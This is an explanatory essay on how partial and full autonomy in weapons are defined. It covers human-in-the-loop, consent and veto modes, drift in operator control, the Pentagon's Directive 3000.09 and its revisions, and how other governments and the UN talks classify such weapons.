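# Partial and full autonomy in weapons: where the line is drawn and how it moves in use

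## What separates partial from full autonomy

An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human input after someone has switched it on. Few weapons in service fully fit that description. In most modern weapons, a machine does part of the work of an attack and a person does the rest. Governments, militaries and campaign groups have argued for more than a decade about where partial autonomy ends and full autonomy begins. Most of their definitions are based on two acts, choosing the particular target and applying force to it, usually called selecting and engaging.

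*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey of 381 military systems by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), defines autonomy as the ability of a machine to execute a task without human input. This is a less demanding definition than those used in philosophy. Even simple devices meet it, such as a robot vacuum cleaner or a land mine, which explodes without anyone's approval. A very sophisticated missile may leave more of the decision to a person than a mine does.

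### The steps of an attack

The engagement sequence for a guided weapon can be divided into six steps: detect an object, classify it, select it as a target, decide to fire, guide the weapon, and assess the result. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) divides the sequence further, listing tracking, cueing, prioritising, aiming, timing and detonation as separate tasks, but six steps are enough to show where the disagreement lies.

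Machines took over the guidance of weapons early. In the Second World War, the German navy's Zaunkönig (Wren) torpedo ran straight for 400 metres and then switched on two underwater microphones, which steered it towards the noise of a ship's propeller. Submarine crews found a ship before firing, and relied on the microphones to correct their aim rather than to find a target.

Classification came next, with the automatic target recognition that engineers developed in the 1970s. SIPRI found that the versions in service in 2017 still worked on the same principle: software checks whether the sensor data match any signature in a stored library, such as a tank's shape and height or a submarine's sound. The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that defends warships at close range, applies three tests to an incoming object: whether it is getting closer, whether it is on course to hit the ship, and whether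 its speed is within limits the crew can adjust. Target recognition software worked well against a plain background in good weather but much worse in clutter. The few weapons that could recognise people could not tell soldiers from civilians. Some newer weapons go further. According to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 Just Security article, Russia's V2U, a drone that searches for a target and crashes into it, can reportedly perceive, select and attack targets using onboard AI, with no operator.

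The disputed steps are the two in the middle, selecting the target and deciding to fire. SIPRI counted 154 systems in which machines did some or all of the targeting. In 50 of them, the machine advised and a person decided whether to attack. Another 49 could attack without a person's direct involvement, mostly to protect ships, bases or vehicles against incoming projectiles. For 31 more, public sources did not make clear which was the case, and the remaining 24 were almost all unarmed reconnaissance systems. The counts date from 2017, but they show that machine targeting was already common then, and that militaries had mostly kept the decision to fire for people except where people were too slow.

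Scharre and Horowitz class a fighter pilot's attack on an aircraft beyond visual range as a human choice of target, even though nearly every step is automatic. The pilot never sees the target, even in an image. A computer identifies it, typically from radar data, and the missile may fly to a point in the sky before its own seeker starts looking for a target. They call the choice human because the pilot weighed the radar data against altitude, speed, identification signals and the general situation, and then picked that aircraft. A sceptic could fairly object that almost everything the pilot weighed came from a machine. That objection concerns the quality of the decision, whereas official definitions mostly depend only on whether a person made one.

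### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Three phrases dominate the public debate. A person is "in the loop" if the weapon attacks only targets that a person has chosen, "on the loop" if the weapon chooses and attacks targets by itself while someone watches and can stop it, and "out of the loop" if nobody can intervene. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, matches these phrases to the three kinds of weapon in the Pentagon's policy: semi-autonomous, operator-supervised autonomous, and autonomous without supervision.

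Whether a person is "in the loop" depends on whether they chose the specific target, not on whether they can control the weapon in flight. Many "fire and forget" missiles cannot be recalled after launch, yet the person who launched them counts as in the loop because that person picked the target. The Israeli Harpy flies a search pattern over a wide area and dives on any enemy radar it detects. The person who launches it knows what kind of target it will hit and roughly where, but not which radar, so Scharre and Horowitz classify it as a weapon with the human out of the loop.

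For weapons that a crew supervises, the practical difference is whether the weapon fires only after a person approves (consent mode) or fires unless a person stops it (veto mode). SIPRI found both modes in the fire control of air defence systems. With one slow target and an alert operator, the two may well give the same result. They differ when the operator does nothing, whether from doubt, distraction or lack of time. Inaction in consent mode leaves people on the ground in danger if the object on the screen is a real missile, while inaction in veto mode launches an interceptor even if the object is an airliner carrying passengers.

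An operator also needs time to veto a shot. The British Rapier air defence missile took six seconds from detection to launch, which left a little time to intervene. There is no such time with active protection systems, which shoot down anti-tank rockets and missiles just before they hit a vehicle. A system that needs 300 milliseconds to react can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it was fired from at least 400 metres away, and some systems react in under a millisecond. The crew can switch such a system off, but they cannot veto a shot. Scharre and Horowitz concede that operators of supervised defences in general may be too late to prevent a wrong engagement and able only to prevent the next one. A human "on the loop" may therefore be able to veto each shot or only to stop the system from firing again, and it is of little use to know that a weapon has human supervision without knowing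 which power the supervisor has.

### Why one number per weapon misleads

Engineers were drawing finer distinctions than partial and full autonomy long before the debate on autonomous weapons. The best-known scale has ten levels and goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army Research Laboratory report on air defence, adapts a later version by Sheridan. At level 1 the operator does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers options, narrows them down, then recommends one. At level 5 it carries out the recommendation if the operator approves (consent mode), and at level 6 it gives the operator a limited time to object before it acts (veto mode). From level 7 upwards the computer acts first, and the levels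 differ in what it reports to the operator afterwards. At level 10 it ignores the operator.

Such a scale works well for one task, but not for a whole weapon. A homing missile might be at level 10 for steering and level 1 for choosing a target, and the average of the two would describe neither. Scharre and Horowitz call it meaningless to label a machine autonomous without naming the task. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2012 that defining levels of autonomy wasted time and money. That conclusion is fair for grading whole weapons but seems too sweeping for single tasks, since the step from level 5 to level 6 changes who must act to prevent a launch.

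A weapon's level of autonomy can also change during a shift, which a single number for the whole weapon doesn't show. The operator of a Patriot, the US Army's main air defence missile, hands control to the computer by switching from semi-automatic to automatic for an incoming ballistic missile, and can take it back. The missile, radar and software stay the same throughout. Hawley and colleagues use Sheridan's term "trading control" for this passing of control between operator and computer.

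### Four places where the line can sit

If autonomy belongs to a function and a mode, two people can classify the same weapon differently without either being wrong, because one is describing the machine and the other its use. The line between partial and full autonomy can depend on what the weapon can do, how its crew has set it, what the rules permit, or what the crew does in practice.

The Super aEgis II, a South Korean gun turret, shows the gap between what a weapon can do and how it is set. Its maker, DODAAM, built it to detect, warn and shoot people without help. Prospective buyers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the company added a choice of three modes, with a human in, on or out of the loop. In the most restrictive mode, an operator must enter a password to unlock the gun and then give the command to shoot. According to SIPRI, DODAAM was reporting by 2017 that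 all its customers used that mode. This is the vendor's own account, and the turret still had the other two modes.

Rules for using a weapon can keep it partially autonomous when its hardware alone would make it fully autonomous. The pilot's missile that starts searching only after launch will home in on whatever matches its settings. Tactics and procedures make it a weapon for a chosen target by ensuring that only the intended aircraft are in the seeker's view when it switches on. The Altius drones made by the American company Anduril are a similar case. Just Security notes that they can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks among themselves, and that the company has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop". Yet in a 2023 interview Anduril's chief executive described an operator who makes the final call on each attack. The drones' class therefore depends on whether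 they are judged by their capability or their reported use. Just Security concludes that a weapon is autonomous partly because someone chooses to let it act alone. That accurately describes how a force fights today, but a force that has the capability could start using it with one switch or one order, so outsiders have good reason to keep asking about the hardware.

Practice is the hardest of the four to observe. Even when a rule requires approval for every launch and the switch is set to require consent, the operator may approve whatever appears on the screen.

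### One battery under four settings

In a hypothetical case, a battery of interceptor missiles defends a town. Its radar detects a rocket 30 seconds before impact. Tracking and classification take eight seconds, and an interceptor will miss if it launches less than 12 seconds before impact. That leaves ten seconds to decide whether to launch, from second 8 to second 18 after detection. Nobody can recall an interceptor after launch.

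| Setting | What the machine does | What a person does | Last human decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator selects | Shows all tracks on a screen | Picks the rocket and fires at second 15 | The launch command, second 15 |
| Consent mode | Picks the rocket, assigns an interceptor and asks for approval | Approves at second 12 | The approval, second 12 |
| Veto mode | Picks the rocket and launches at second 18 | Watches, and can press stop | The last chance to stop, second 18 |
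| Unattended | Picks the rocket and launches | Switched the battery on at six that morning, with a zone and target criteria | None about this rocket; the nearest is the switching-on, hours earlier |

The hardware is the same in every row and can always run unattended, so the battery is fully autonomous throughout if classified by capability. If it is classified by setting, a person is in the loop when the operator selects or consents, on the loop in veto mode, and out of the loop when no one is at the console. Consent mode is harder to classify because the computer picked the rocket and the person only agreed. SIPRI counts such arrangements as in the loop, and Just Security in effect does the same for the Altius.

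The table also shows that a later decision is not always a stronger one. The last human decision comes six seconds later in veto mode than in consent mode, but in veto mode it may consist only of an operator failing to press a button.

Suppose ten rockets arrive together and share the same ten-second window. One operator in consent mode has a second to decide on each. The switch is still set to consent, and the log records ten approvals, as the rules require. Neither shows whether the operator judged ten targets or merely kept pace with the prompts, and people are prone to automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without adequate checking.

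### Drift

Drift is a change in who or what makes the targeting decision in practice while the weapon's official class stays the same. If the operator in the example once examined each track and now approves on reflex, the battery has drifted, even if its software and rules are the same. The term also covers cases where people quietly loosen the definition of the class itself, as when officers begin to read "a group of targets that an operator has selected" to include any tank in the district.

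Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, make the fullest case that something like this has happened in air defence. They catalogued automated features in 28 systems and examined five incidents in which such systems brought down airliners or friendly aircraft. They argue that as militaries automated one task after another, operators went from active control to passive supervision, and a smaller human role came to seem normal without any government saying so. The catalogue supports the claim about operators' changing role better than the claim about what came to seem normal. The five incidents can show that operators had little control on those occasions, but they are a poor guide to ordinary use, and researchers must infer a norm that nobody has stated. Bode and Watts also write as supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons. Still, the process they describe does not require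 bad faith, since officials can approve each upgrade without anyone approving the combined effect.

Even when an openly decided change of policy loosens limits further than drift would, legislators know that it has happened and who is answerable for it. In mid-2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, within 90 days. US law requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the defence committees of Congress within 30 days of any change to that directive and to explain the reasons.

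They get no such notice of drift. SIPRI's researchers found too little public information on the rules of engagement for air defence systems to compare those rules in detail, and even a complete set would not show what an operator does with ten seconds to decide.

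## How the Pentagon's directive classifies weapons

Directive 3000.09 is an order from the Pentagon's leaders to their own staff. The campaign group Human Rights Watch points out that it does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones. The Department of Defense issued the first version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and replaced it in 2023 with a version of the same title. The Pentagon must report changes to the directive to Congress. Both versions sort weapons into classes, and a weapon's class and purpose determine whether a few very senior officials must approve it in addition to the usual checks.

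Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, two of the directive's main interpreters, also helped to write it. Scharre led the working group that drafted the 2012 text, and Horowitz worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote it a decade later. They also made the 2015 classifications of the Harpy and the fighter pilot's missile. Few people know better what the drafters meant, but neither man is a disinterested judge of the result.

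### Three classes that overlap

Both versions of the directive define an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets by itself. Operator-supervised weapons are a subclass, designed so that an operator can step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". An active protection system could qualify as operator-supervised even if its crew cannot veto each shot, as long as they can switch it off before a malfunction does unacceptable damage. The directive does not define what level of damage is unacceptable.

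A semi-autonomous weapon "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The system may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and guide the weapon to the target, as long as the operator decides which targets to attack. Consent mode therefore counts as semi-autonomous.

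In the 2012 directive, "target selection" meant the determination that a target "is to be engaged", which is a decision. Since 2023 it has meant the identification of a target for engagement, which sounds more like what the software does in consent mode before anyone approves. Weapons in this mode probably remain semi-autonomous, because the glossary still allows a semi-autonomous weapon to identify potential targets.

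The definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons also overlap. The first depends on what a weapon *can* do and the second on what its owner *intends*, so a drone that can choose its own targets fits both if its owner means to use it only on targets a person has chosen. In deciding which weapons need senior review, the 2023 text gives more weight to capability. A weapon is exempt as semi-autonomous only if it has no mode of operation in which it is meant to work autonomously. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, a clause-by-clause commentary, takes this to mean that any weapon with an autonomous mode needs review unless another exemption covers it. The directive's flow chart words the test differently, exempting a weapon that is "only intended to be used as" a semi-autonomous one. A gun turret with an autonomous mode that the army has promised never to switch on might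 therefore fail the test in the text but pass the one in the chart.

The directive does not cover some weapons, including mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by laser or wire, and cyber weapons, although a land mine arguably fits the definition of an autonomous weapon quite well. It also does not cover systems that are not weapons, such as software that suggests targets to a headquarters. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes extending the directive to such software.

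### Missiles that look for their target after launch

The directive's glossary classes a homing missile that starts looking for its target only after launch as semi-autonomous if the people firing it use tactics and procedures "to maximize the probability that the only targets within the seeker's acquisition basket" are the ones an operator selected. The acquisition basket is the area in which the seeker can find a target when it switches on. A strict reading might otherwise class such a missile as autonomous.

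If a missile needs ten minutes to reach an enemy frigate, a frigate moving at 30 knots can travel five nautical miles in that time, so the seeker has to cover a circle of about 79 square nautical miles to be sure of finding it. If the flight takes twenty minutes, the circle is four times as large. In an empty ocean, the frigate will be the only ship in either circle, but in a busy strait there may also be a ferry. If the seeker cannot tell the two apart, the crew's choice of the frigate does not determine which ship the missile hits.

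The same missile can be semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on the shipping traffic and how carefully the crew planned the shot. The directive calls for the crew to maximise the probability that the missile's seeker will find only the targets they selected, but it sets no minimum. In a crowded strait, even the best achievable probability may not be very high.

An operator may also select a "specific target group" instead of a single target. The 2012 text used this phrase without defining it. The 2023 text made the line stricter, in part by defining the phrase as a discrete group, such as a particular flight of aircraft or formation of tanks, and ruling out a general class or type of target, such as a certain model of tank. An operator who sends a weapon to attack every tank of one model in a district has therefore not selected a target group, even if the description of the tank is exact.

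### A tank formation that scatters

Noah Tan tests this definition with a hypothetical in the July 2026 Just Security article. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular tank formation that aerial reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to look for cover. Tan thinks the directive is unclear on whether the drones may then search for the tanks one by one. He thinks such a search would arguably break the chain of human judgment, and that it would be unclear whether the commander who approved the original target was responsible if the drones then violated the laws of war.

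The directive's text contains more of an answer than Tan finds in it. If each drone locked on to one tank before the formation broke up and has tracked it since, the operator's selection still holds, because a semi-autonomous weapon may home in on a selected target. If the drones instead arrive later and attack whatever matches that tank model's shape, they are attacking a type of target, which is not a specific target group.

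The difficult case is in between, when the tanks are probably the same ones. Tanks driving at 20 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within about 6.7 kilometres after 20 minutes, an area of some 140 square kilometres, and that area grows further while the drones are in flight. If reconnaissance had shown no other tanks in the area, the commander could argue by analogy with the frigate in the empty ocean. The argument fails if a second formation, or a friendly one, might have driven through in the meantime.

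The directive also requires engagements to stay within a time, an area and other limits that fit the intentions of the commander and operator. A weapon that cannot keep to these limits must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input". Drones with a working radio link could get an operator's decision on whether to continue, and drones without one should break off. But a commander who had intended from the start to destroy every tank in the area could meet this requirement without having selected a single tank. The directive allows an army to develop drones for such a search, but the army must treat them as autonomous weapons and send them for senior review.

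### Which weapons need senior review

Senior officials review the weapon twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Formal development begins roughly when a project leaves the prototype stage. The first review requires approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The second requires approval from the same officials, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

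The directive's flow chart lets a weapon skip this review if the answer to any of these questions is yes:

- Does an earlier senior approval cover the weapon, or is it only for semi-autonomous use?
- Is it an operator-supervised system that defends bases with people in them, or crewed vehicles and ships, against time-critical or saturation attacks, and that targets only equipment?
- Is it an operator-supervised system that defends uncrewed vehicles or vessels and targets only equipment?
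- Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming, against equipment?

A saturation attack has more incoming weapons than a crew can handle one at a time. The Phalanx gun passes the second question because a crew supervises it and it defends their own ship. The Harpy would pass none of the questions if the Pentagon wanted to buy it. It attacks equipment, but it searches for radars to destroy and does not defend anything.

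Exempt weapons must still go through ordinary testing and legal review. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an article written to correct myths about the policy, Horowitz (2025) stresses that the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon and does not regulate research, experiments or prototypes. But the directive's definition of fielding includes putting a prototype into operational use, so a drone that needs no senior approval while a laboratory is testing it does need approval if a unit takes it to war and no exemption covers it.

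Horowitz describes the review as a simple checklist based on existing rules. Before development, officials verify, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment, limits engagements in time and area, and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before fielding, they look for evidence on points where plans were enough at the development stage, including a demonstration that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it behaves in unintended ways.

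The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". Under the 2012 directive, a waiver could not remove the legal review. The 2023 version drops that exception from its waiver clause, but elsewhere it still requires the armed services to review the legality of every weapon it covers. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

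Very little is known about how the review works in practice. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had been required to undergo it. Either no project had met the criteria, or officials had waived the review for those that had. The Pentagon has since become less forthcoming, and it declined to discuss particular weapons for DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Congress has ordered annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029, but outsiders must still judge the review mostly by its text.

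### What changed between 2012 and 2023

| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt defence of bases | Supervised weapons defending bases with people in them | Also networked weapons that stand somewhere else |
| Exempt defence of vehicles and ships | Supervised weapons on board crewed ones | Also networked weapons, and the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
| Targets of exempt supervised defences | Any, "with the exception of selecting humans as targets" | "Materiel targets" |
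| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not pick new targets | No equivalent clause |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, geographic area and other constraints |
| Purpose of testing and training | To "ensure" that weapons work as anticipated | To "provide sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Approved weapons that change | No rule on when an approval lapses | New senior review after a substantial change |

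The revision tightened the directive in some ways and loosened it in others. Scharre concludes from the new geographic limit that the Pentagon cannot field an autonomous weapon that roams without limits in space or time. He and Human Rights Watch both find "sufficient confidence" weaker than "ensure". "Sufficient confidence" may also be more realistic, since no amount of testing can ensure how a weapon will perform against an enemy who adapts, but someone then has to decide how much confidence is sufficient.

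The exemptions grew. Under the 2012 text, Scharre explains, an exempt weapon had to be in the same place as the people it defended, so that someone could physically shut it down if it malfunctioned. The networked version allows the supervisor and the launcher to be in different places. Breaking Defense concludes that the weapon may still fire if the network fails and nobody is at the launcher. The text does not expressly permit this, but it defines a supervised weapon by its design, so losing the link to its supervisor does not by itself remove a launcher from the class.

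The exemption for uncrewed vehicles is broader still. Weapons defending bases and crewed ships are exempt only if they are for local defence against time-critical or saturation attacks, but Scharre notes that this condition doesn't apply to weapons defending uncrewed vehicles. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the exemption depends heavily on the word "defending". He imagined a robot dog that carries supplies and has an autonomous cannon to protect itself. If it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them, and no senior official would have had to approve the cannon. The example is less alarming because an operator would still have to supervise the weapon, but Kallenborn is right that almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could be described as defending the drone.

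Replacing the bar on selecting humans with the term "materiel targets" matters less. Materiel is the military's word for equipment, and Scharre considers the substance unchanged. The old wording did not protect the crew of a tank or an aircraft, so Kallenborn's objection that tanks usually have people inside applies to both versions. Neither version prohibits autonomous weapons that target people; they only require senior review, which the deputy secretary can waive.

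### The clause on lost communications

The 2012 text required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if communications were degraded or lost, they would not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. A drone that lost its link could finish an attack on a chosen target, circle, fly home or crash, but it could not select and attack a new target. The 2023 text omits this rule and has no other clause that replaces it.

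The change is limited because both versions require senior approval for a drone designed to hunt on its own after losing its link. The 2012 rule set a condition for skipping senior review, so a drone that failed it could still go ahead if senior officials approved. Under the 2023 text, the drone needs their approval because it has an intended autonomous mode.

The 2012 and 2023 versions of the directive differ more for a drone that was never meant to choose its own targets. The 2012 version explicitly required designers to prevent it from doing so if it lost its communications link. The 2023 version covers a lost link under its general rules. A weapon must break off or ask for instructions if it cannot stay within the intended limits, and testing must reduce the risk of failures, including those caused by jamming and poor communications. Those rules should catch a drone that starts choosing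 targets after losing its link, provided testers think to cut the link during a trial and watch what the drone does.

In his note on the paragraph, Scharre discusses the new wording about autonomous modes but not the missing sentence. Horowitz gives a general motive for the rewrite that may be relevant, though he does not connect it to the deleted clause. He writes that the war in Ukraine had shown that AI-enabled weapons were useful, and also necessary because electronic warfare can disrupt remotely piloted systems.

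### When a changed weapon needs new approval

A software update can change what a weapon attacks without changing its hardware. Under the 2023 version of the directive, a weapon therefore needs both senior approvals again if a change is substantial enough to take it outside what the officials approved. The change can be to the weapon's algorithms, to its intended missions, environments or targets, or to the countermeasures expected from an enemy. Scharre calls this addition particularly consequential.

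Suppose officials have approved a drone that finds and attacks mobile radars in the desert. An update that helps it recognise the same radars faster would probably not need a new review. Adding missile launchers to its target library would need one, because that changes what the drone can attack. Sending the drone to a country where radars stand next to apartment blocks might also need a new review, even with the same software.

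The directive largely leaves it to the armed service that owns the weapon to decide first what "substantially" means in cases between these. On request, the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, a panel of Pentagon staff that the 2023 revision created, advises the service on whether a review is necessary. The revision also requires programme staff to document why they consider a weapon exempt. Scharre explains that the acquisition process previously had no such step, so a weapon could reach the field without anyone asking whether it needed a review.

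Commanders must also get the senior officials' approval before using or modifying a weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemptions. None of these rules covers an operator who gradually begins to approve every track by reflex. This change does not trigger a new review because the algorithm, mission, environment, targets and countermeasures have not changed.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

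The directive requires that weapons of every class allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". This phrase has been central to the US position in international talks, and the 2023 rewrite did not change it. The glossary does not define "appropriate" or "judgment".

Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop, and Horowitz writes that the omission was intentional. Many people, including officers, think it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes a colonel in the Pentagon's counter-drone office who said in 2021 that existing policy required a person to authorise each engagement, and says he was "simply wrong". In June 2026 a Pentagon official cited the directive in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* to claim that a human operator "has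 always been in the loop".

Horowitz defends the standard by arguing that people exercise judgment before a weapon fires, and not necessarily over each target. With today's radar-guided missiles, a commander authorises the use of force and an operator launches a weapon that nobody can call back. He argues that a missile that used computer vision to find its target after launch would involve the same two human judgments. In his harder example, a commander sends an uncrewed aircraft to attack enemy bombers, the aircraft fires at those it identifies, and the commander remains accountable. He thinks a rule requiring constant supervision would exclude many precision weapons that armies already use.

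US governments have defended the vagueness on similar grounds. Just Security reports that the US mission to the United Nations called it deliberate in a 2016 statement, because the right level of judgment changes with the weapon's environment. A 2018 US white paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, adds that the right level can differ even between functions of the same weapon. This position is reasonable, because a gun shooting at missiles over open sea and a robot tank in a town should not have to meet the same rule. Horowitz expects the tank to need much more oversight.

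Human Rights Watch objects that neither version makes clear what an appropriate level is or who will determine it. The second half is too strong for weapons that go to senior review, since three named officials must verify that the design allows for appropriate judgment. The first half is harder to answer. If a commander supplies the necessary judgment by authorising a mission, it is hard to think of a weapon used on purpose that would fail the standard. The crew of the older radar-guided missile tried to make sure that it would find the aircraft they had picked, while the crew of Horowitz's newer missile may have picked only a patch of sky. Testers cannot tell from the phrase "appropriate level" whether that difference is acceptable.

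Other parts of the directive can be tested in trials, which can show whether a trained operator understands from the screen what the weapon will do next, whether the off switch works, and whether the weapon stops at the edge of its area. In practice, most of the restraint comes from such requirements and from the habit of reading the directive as stricter than it is. Horowitz wants to end that habit because he thinks it holds back useful weapons. If the Pentagon followed his advice, it could become considerably less restrained without changing the text.

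### The revision ordered in 2026

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. The memorandum also requires a review of the directive every year. The 2012 text already set a five-year deadline for renewal or cancellation, so CSIS overstates the novelty when it calls the yearly review the policy's first fixed revision cycle. A yearly cycle is still much faster than the gap of about ten years between the two main versions.

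The memorandum says little about what should change, and does not mention the three classes, the exemptions or the phrase about human judgment. The new text is to support the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and to fit a general policy of removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment while making sure that AI systems are reliable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. Applied literally to each weapon, that would be stricter than anything in the 2023 text, because nobody can monitor or correct a drone that has lost its link. That reading seems unlikely, since the order is meant to speed up adoption.

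Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, feared a change in the other direction. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks of a revision that sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced human judgment. Horowitz told NOTUS he was less worried because he trusts the military to want weapons that work reliably. He would still welcome a law on the human role in decisions to use force. The Senate's draft defence bill would write some of the directive's testing rules into law.

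By early December 2026, three months after the deadline, the Pentagon had not published a new version of the directive. It may be late, or it may have finished a new version without releasing it. Until one is public, the 2023 version is the latest one that people outside the government can check a weapon against.

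## How other governments and the UN talks classify the same weapons

Other governments define autonomous weapons differently from the Pentagon, and diplomats have been looking for a common definition in Geneva since 2014. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states and separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon, such as land mines. They disagree mainly about what counts as selecting a target.

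Much of the disagreement arises because the parties want a definition for different purposes. A government that expects a ban on autonomous weapons has good reason to define them narrowly, so that the ban doesn't cover its own weapons. An organisation that wants to ban a few autonomous weapons and set conditions on the rest can accept a broad definition, because most of the weapons covered would stay legal.

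### The Red Cross and China

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which watches over the laws of war, sets a low threshold. It considers a weapon autonomous, however simple its software, if it selects and engages targets without human intervention. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, traces this wording to 2015, when the ICRC explained that "selecting" included searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target. The ICRC is concerned that the person who activates the weapon does not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where, and it has accordingly described mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons.

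This broad definition covers weapons that many armed forces already own. More than twenty countries besides the United States have bought the Phalanx gun alone. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule restricting the others to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks and warships. That rule would exclude a bus carrying soldiers, which is a military objective only while it carries them and may be full of commuters by the time the weapon arrives. A Phalanx firing at missiles would remain lawful under both rules. The difficulty with the low threshold is political, because the ICRC has to convince the owners of such weapons that regulation will not turn into prohibition.

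China's threshold is the highest. Its 2018 position paper for the UN talks lists five characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon:

- It is lethal.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point in the task.
- Nobody can terminate it once it has started.
- Its effects are indiscriminate.
- It evolves, learning by itself and expanding its functions beyond what people expected.

A weapon must have all five characteristics to belong to this class, so a working off switch is enough to exclude it. In 2022 China called weapons with these characteristics unacceptable and proposed treating other autonomous weapons as acceptable if they comply with the laws of war. Few generals would want a weapon that they could not stop and that taught itself new functions, so a ban on this class would barely restrict China. China can therefore support a ban while it continues to develop autonomous weapons.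 The disadvantage for China is that a treaty on these terms would not restrain American weapons either.

### Britain, France and Russia

For most of the 2010s, British doctrine reserved the word "autonomous" for machines that could understand a commander's higher-level intent and work out their own way to achieve it. No such weapon existed, so ministers could truthfully say that Britain had none. Sari reports that in 2018 Britain told the UN talks that systems such as the Phalanx detect targets using parameters a controller has specified, but cannot both detect and select a target through their own reasoning. That same year, a House of Lords committee complained that the British definition differed from those of other governments.

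In 2022 Britain joined the United States and four other governments in a paper on autonomy in "the identification, selection, or engagement of a target", a much lower threshold than its earlier one. Its own 2022 policy rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". In 2024 the government declined to adopt an official definition of autonomous weapons, which leaves it free to judge each weapon by its use but makes it hard for outsiders to tell which weapons the policy rules out.

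France distinguishes between fully and partially autonomous weapons. A fully autonomous weapon could set or change its own mission outside any human chain of command, and France has promised not to build one. A partially autonomous weapon may identify, classify, intercept and engage targets by itself within a framework set by a commander. This second class includes much of what the Pentagon simply calls autonomous. France's promise probably does not cover weapons like the Harpy, an Israeli drone that searches for radars.

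Two tiers give France a ban it can support and a regulated class in which it can keep developing weapons. Many governments now favour this kind of approach. In the transcripts of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Switzerland names a two-tier approach as one of its tests for an acceptable text. The UN drafts divide the tiers differently from France, by whether a weapon can be used lawfully rather than by how autonomous it is. They prohibit weapons if nobody can anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires, and they regulate the rest.

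Russia has defined a lethal autonomous weapon as an unmanned technical means "other than ordnance" that carries out missions without any operator involvement. Ordnance includes munitions, so the definition arguably excludes drones that crash into their targets, such as Russia's own V2U. This exception is convenient for Russia, which uses large numbers of these one-way attack drones. An armed drone that flies home after an attack could still meet the definition.

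NATO's members do not share one definition of autonomous weapons, and the alliance has mostly avoided the question. Its 2021 principles for the responsible use of AI apply to any military software, including missile seekers and headquarters planning tools. They call for lawfulness, accountability, explainability, reliability, governability and efforts to reduce bias. Governability is the most relevant to weapons because it includes being able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. France and the United States can both accept this principle without agreeing on what to call the system.

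Ukraine has no formal legal or policy definition of an autonomous weapon, according to CSIS. This is an advantage in wartime, because new drones don't have to wait for officials to classify them. The laws of war still apply, including the duty to review new weapons. But if an update turns a drone that follows a chosen target into one that picks its own, the drone does not change official class, so no class-based rule can require anyone to approve the update.

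### The working definition of 2026

The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts, which does the detailed work on autonomous weapons and decides by consensus, adopted a report on 4 September 2026. Paragraph 25 of the report describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target with deadly effect "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

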